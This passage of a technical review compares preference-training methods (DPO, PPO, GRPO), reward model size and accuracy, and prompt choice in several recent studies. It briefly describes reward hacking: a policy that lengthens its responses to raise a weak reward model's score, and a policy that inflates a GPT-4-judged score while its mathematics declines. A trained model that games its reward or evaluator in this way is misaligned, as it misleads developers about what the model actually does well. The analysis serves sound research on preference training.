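The averages ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Most of the improvement over the starting model was in truthfulness and instruction following, while factual knowledge scores stayed within a point of the starting model's on every dataset. The number of comparisons mattered little. HelpSteer has a seventeenth as many comparisons as HH-RLHF, a dataset of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, but did as well.

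The best results came from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 scored responses from many language models. Averaging separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty worked slightly better than asking for one overall score. Ivison and colleagues also trained on three sets of 10,000 comparisons, drawn from UltraFeedback's strongest, middling and weakest models. The resulting models averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so the quality of the responses made little difference. They concluded that the choice of preferred response matters more than how good the two responses are.

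They then trained with both DPO and PPO on five of the datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 comparisons. PPO scored higher on all five, by an average of 0.7 points. The difference was 0.1 on HH-RLHF and 1.2 on both UltraFeedback and Chatbot Arena 2023. Compared with DPO, PPO averaged 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 higher on reasoning, but 2.5 lower on truthfulness. It also averaged 2.3 points higher on safety, but only because of Chatbot Arena, where training reduced safety less with PPO than with DPO. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety scores were slightly lower on average.

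PPO also took much longer than DPO. On UltraFeedback, training the reward model took ten hours and the PPO run took another three days, while DPO took nine hours.

### Why better reward models barely helped

For the third comparison, Ivison and colleagues kept PPO and changed the reward model. They trained reward models with 13 billion and 70 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback alone or on a mixture of six datasets with about 260,000 comparisons. In the table below, RewardBench measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The best-of-16 column shows the average benchmark score when the starting model generates 16 answers and the one the reward model scores highest is used.

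| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | School mathematics after PPO | All benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The 13B reward model trained on the mixture scored almost 19 points higher on RewardBench than the 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, but using it in PPO produced a slightly worse policy. Only the 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback improved the overall result, by 0.6 points, and most of that gain came from mathematics.

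This weakens the case that the reward model matters most. Part of the explanation is that best-of-16 uses the reward model to score answers to the test question itself, while PPO uses it to score answers to the training prompts, so what the policy learns has to generalize to the test. Results with different prompts support this explanation. When Ivison and colleagues trained on prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, either 70B reward model gave a significant improvement, and the best policy went from 46% to 62%. The 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on any prompts other than UltraFeedback's, probably because it scored answers to unfamiliar questions inaccurately.

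The average also understates the effect, because a sixth of its weight goes to factual knowledge, which no preference training changed. The runs with 70B reward models used a smaller β than those with 13B models (0.0325 instead of 0.05), because lowering β caused fewer problems with the larger models. The comparison therefore changed both reward model size and β.

The reward still matters despite this result. In PPO, preference data reach the policy only through the reward model, and training that model on different judgments changed the policy a great deal. When Ivison and colleagues replaced Chatbot Arena 2023 with UltraFeedback and kept PPO, only the reward model's training data and the prompts changed, and the average score rose from 55.9 to 62.2. Once the judgments were good, a larger reward model or additional datasets changed the policy very little.

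### How the ranking depends on the options

Ivison and colleagues ranked preference data as having the largest effect on the result, followed by the algorithm, the reward model, and the prompts. They compared 14 datasets but only two algorithms, and they made the full dataset comparison with DPO. Using DPO made little difference to that comparison. On the five datasets they also used with PPO, the gap between best and worst was 6.3 points under both algorithms, and the datasets came in the same order.

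The number and choice of options matter more. The table below shows the gap between the best and worst averages for different sets of options from the same experiments.

| Options compared | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| All 14 datasets | 9.5 |
| The 12 datasets other than Chatbot Arena | 4.8 |
| Two ways of scoring UltraFeedback | 0.7 |
| DPO and PPO, averaged over five datasets | 0.7 |
| DPO and PPO on UltraFeedback | 1.2 |
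| Four reward models | 1.2 |
| Two sets of prompts, Llama 2 policy | 0.4 |
| Two sets of prompts, Llama 3 policy | 6.9 |

A developer choosing between the two versions of UltraFeedback would find that data and algorithm matter equally, while one considering Chatbot Arena would find that data matters far more. The gap between the best and worst options also tends to widen by chance as options are added. If options are random draws from one normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.13 standard deviations for two options, 2.06 for four and 3.41 for fourteen. Dividing the observed gaps by these numbers gives 2.8 points for data and 0.6 for both the algorithm and the reward model, so data would still rank first by a wide margin, but the other two would tie.

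Ivison and colleagues also tested a narrow set of algorithms, comparing DPO only with a PPO that they had already tuned. They mention that PPO runs sometimes collapsed completely when they made more than one pass over the prompts. Xu and colleagues included an untuned PPO, which halved a model's success at programming. If Ivison and colleagues had included one as a third option, the choice of algorithm could have had the largest effect on their results.

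The order also changed with the starting model. By size of effect, the choice of prompts would rank first on Llama 3 and last on Llama 2. In a smaller test on Llama 3 8B, moving from DPO to PPO added 0.8 points, and moving from an 8B to a 70B reward model added another 0.9. Adding mathematics and coding prompts then cut the average from 65.8 to 58.9, mostly because reasoning fell by 20 points. The same change had lowered it by 0.4 points on Llama 2.

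These results show that each factor's contribution depends on the others, which a single ranking doesn't reflect. PPO's advantage was twelve times as large on UltraFeedback as on HH-RLHF, and a large reward model helped most with prompts that matched the test. The ranking therefore describes what worked with these datasets and this model. It is good evidence that choosing a poor public dataset can reduce performance more than choosing DPO over a tuned PPO, but weak evidence about the order of the other factors.

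### Why accuracy predicts results poorly

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test of reward models that developers can run before spending days on PPO. It has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four.

The benchmark predicted best-of-16 results well, with a correlation of 0.87 between scores and average performance on other tasks across 113 reward models. It predicted PPO results less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B with PPO. Very poor reward models gave poor policies, but those with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 gave policies of about the same quality, close to what DPO achieved on the same preference data.

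Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues traced this to two kinds of mismatch. The one with the stronger effect occurred when developers had built the reward model on a different model from the policy, even if both descended from the same version of Llama. The other occurred when the reward model had been trained on a different collection of prompts from the one PPO used. The researchers advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy instead of downloading the finished reward model.

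Accuracy also ignores how far apart the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues from 2025, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which found that results depend on the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt, as well as on accuracy. A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose the policy has three possible answers to the South African question, and people prefer "Ramaphosa" with advice to check, then "Ramaphosa" alone, then "Zuma". One reward model scores them 0.02, 0.01 and 0, which puts every pair in the right order. Another scores them 1, 1.1 and 0, which gets one of the three pairs wrong. In an idealised run with no KL penalty, where the log-odds between two answers grow at a rate equal to their reward gap, three units of training give these policies:

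| | Pairs in the right order | Ramaphosa with advice | Ramaphosa alone | Zuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Small gaps | 3 of 3 | 21% | 20% | 59% |
| Large gaps | 2 of 3 | 40% | 54% | 6% |

Training with the perfectly accurate reward model has barely changed the policy. It would take about 60 times as much training to make the Zuma answer as rare as it became with the less accurate model, because the speed of this run depends on how spread out the reward model's scores are. The final result depends on accuracy. With unlimited training, the perfectly accurate model would lead to the answer people like best, and the less accurate model would lead to the second best.

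Multiplying every reward by 50 would fix the slow reward model in this example, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by the group's standard deviation. But rescaling cannot help when the gaps between scores are small compared with the random error in them, because it enlarges the error as well. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, saw signs of this when they trained a model to search the web. They ran GRPO with and without the division, using noisy rewards from a model that judged the answers. Accuracy on separate questions was higher without the division at every matched check (55.8 to 64.8%, compared with 49.7 to 58.7%).

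A reward model should sometimes give different answers equal scores. One part of RewardBench 2 uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and gives higher marks to models that score all the right answers close together and well above the wrong ones. At β = 0.1, giving "red" a reward 0.5 higher than "green" multiplies the odds of "red" over "green" in the target distribution by 148. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this gap because it compares a right answer with a wrong one.

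### Larger reward models

In *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025), Wang, Lee and colleagues repeated the test of reward-model size on newer models. They trained reward models of 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters on the same 82,000 comparisons. Just over half of these came from human annotators. The rest paired a good response from a weaker model with a bad response from a stronger one, which the researchers had given a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. These pairs prevent a reward model from succeeding merely by recognising the stronger model's style.

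They used each reward model to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. The main measure was Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions on which a language model judges the responses. After a correction for style, the policy trained with the 72B reward model scored highest. The policy trained with the 7B reward model scored much better without the correction than with it, and its responses grew longer as its reward rose. Response length stayed much more stable with the 72B model.

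On RewardBench, the 7B and 72B models were only about 3 points apart (92.0 and 95.2), so their scores did little to predict this difference in behaviour. In Ivison and colleagues' experiment, a gap of 19 points had made no useful difference. Reward model size had modest effects outside Arena-Hard. The policy trained with the 72B model was about 3% more accurate on the 2025 AIME, and coding scores differed by at most 1%.

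Wang and colleagues also found that adjustments to the algorithm can partly make up for a weak reward model. With the 7B reward model, training collapsed after 350 steps. When they changed how the loss averages over tokens and squeezed the rewards into a range from −1 to 1, it collapsed after 950. The best Arena-Hard score rose from 46.6 to 50.8, or from 43.1 to 45.8 after the correction for style. When they trained a different, stronger policy with the 72B reward model, leaving out these adjustments and the KL penalty did no harm. So how much a better algorithm helps seems to depend on how good the reward model is, which is another reason to distrust a fixed ranking.

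More preference data did not always help. Wang and colleagues started from a 72B model that other researchers had already trained on about 15 million comparisons. It led early in training but finished slightly behind an ordinary 72B model on RewardBench, scoring 94.1 to the ordinary model's 95.2.

### Choosing prompts for a fixed reward model

Rufus-Air, a September 2026 recipe for a 106-billion-parameter model, shows how much the prompts can matter when the reward model and the algorithm stay the same. Chang and colleagues collected no new human annotations. For the final stage of training, they used an open 8-billion-parameter reward model and looked for prompts that it could judge well.

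Chang and colleagues considered prompts from three public preference datasets. HelpSteer3 looked promising because the reward model separated its preferred and rejected responses by the widest margin, 6.7 points on average, compared with 4.2 for HH-RLHF. But when they trained on HelpSteer3's prompts, the reward rose slowly, and scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. They think the reward model could not reliably judge responses to such complex prompts. This fits Razin and colleagues' emphasis on the policy's own responses, because a wide margin between two responses in a dataset does not guarantee useful differences in reward between the responses the policy generates.

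HH-RLHF also caused problems until Chang and colleagues removed its empty and broken examples. They then trained on the remaining 75,815 prompts, and the win rate rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard's second version and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during this stage changed by at most 1.3 points. They report no scores for the failed attempts, so it is unknown how much the poor prompts hurt performance.

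Wang and colleagues' results agree with Malik and colleagues' warning about mismatched prompts. When their prompts differed from the reward model's training data, runs often became unstable or collapsed, and including mathematics prompts in the preference stage lowered the AIME score by 2%. They therefore reused prompts from the reward model's dataset.

Their other warning, about mismatched models, has less support here. Rufus-Air started from a GLM model and its reward model from a Qwen model, and Nemotron-Cascade paired a reward model built on Qwen2.5 with policies built on Qwen3. Both preference stages improved Arena-Hard scores, so the mismatch did not prevent learning. It may still have hurt the results, because neither team tested a matched reward model of equal quality.

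### Updating the reward model during training

Collecting new comparisons can keep a reward model reliable as the policy changes, but it is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a cheaper method called R2M. It gives the reward model the policy's internal activations as well as its text, and updates a small part of the reward model after each change to the policy.

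R2M needs no new labels. For each prompt, it treats the responses that the reward model scored highest and lowest as a new comparison. Late in training, a policy's responses to one prompt become alike and the reward model gives them almost identical scores, which is the low-variance problem again. R2M therefore adds a loss term that pushes the scores apart. Adding R2M to RLOO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 by 5.2 to 8.0 points, or by 2.9 to 6.1 points after correcting for length.

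These updates add no new information about what people want, because the reward model is trained on its own scores. If it mistakenly gives its highest score to a response that exploits an error, the update trains it to score that response even higher. The gains must come from making better use of judgments that people or other models had already given. R2M can't replace asking people about a preference missing from the original comparisons, such as whether users want advice to check sources.

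### Who judged the results

People supplied some of the training comparisons, but none of the figures above from these five works comes from people comparing the trained models' responses. Ivison and colleagues evaluated models with answer keys, software tests, classifiers and GPT-4. Malik and colleagues averaged scores on nine benchmark tasks after PPO. Language models judged the responses for the Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval results.

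This limits what the results show about human preferences, most clearly for Chatbot Arena, where users chose between answers to their own questions. The two Chatbot Arena datasets have the worst overall averages of the 14, almost entirely because of their safety scores. Without that category, the 2023 dataset rises from second-worst to fourth-best. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic responses. If so, the model may have learned their preferences accurately and scored lower as a result. Developers have good safety reasons not to want such a model, but its low score would not show that training failed to capture the users' choices.

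Model judges cause the opposite problem. GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's labels and also the AlpacaEval judgments that make up part of the instruction-following score. When Ivison and colleagues lowered β, so that training optimized the reward more strongly, the policy's AlpacaEval score kept rising while its mathematics got worse. They attribute this to GPT-4 both labeling the training data and judging the evaluation. This overlap weakens the claim that synthetic comparisons are better than human ones at teaching a model what people like, but it cannot explain all of UltraFeedback's 2.9-point lead over HH-RLHF. The instruction-following category contributes 1.2 points of that lead, and most of the rest comes from categories that GPT-4 did not judge.

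The benchmarks also do not measure whether a model reflects disagreement among people. A policy that always suggests coffee and one that suggests it to 80% of users could score the same on mathematics, coding and safety. So the evidence that data choice matters more than the algorithm concerns only capability, safety and the approval of model judges.

Human evaluation on this scale would be expensive. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from an even split by two standard errors takes about 2,500 judgments, so comparing 14 trained models with their starting model would take 35,000. InstructGPT's labellers ranked responses to fewer prompts than that to train its reward model.
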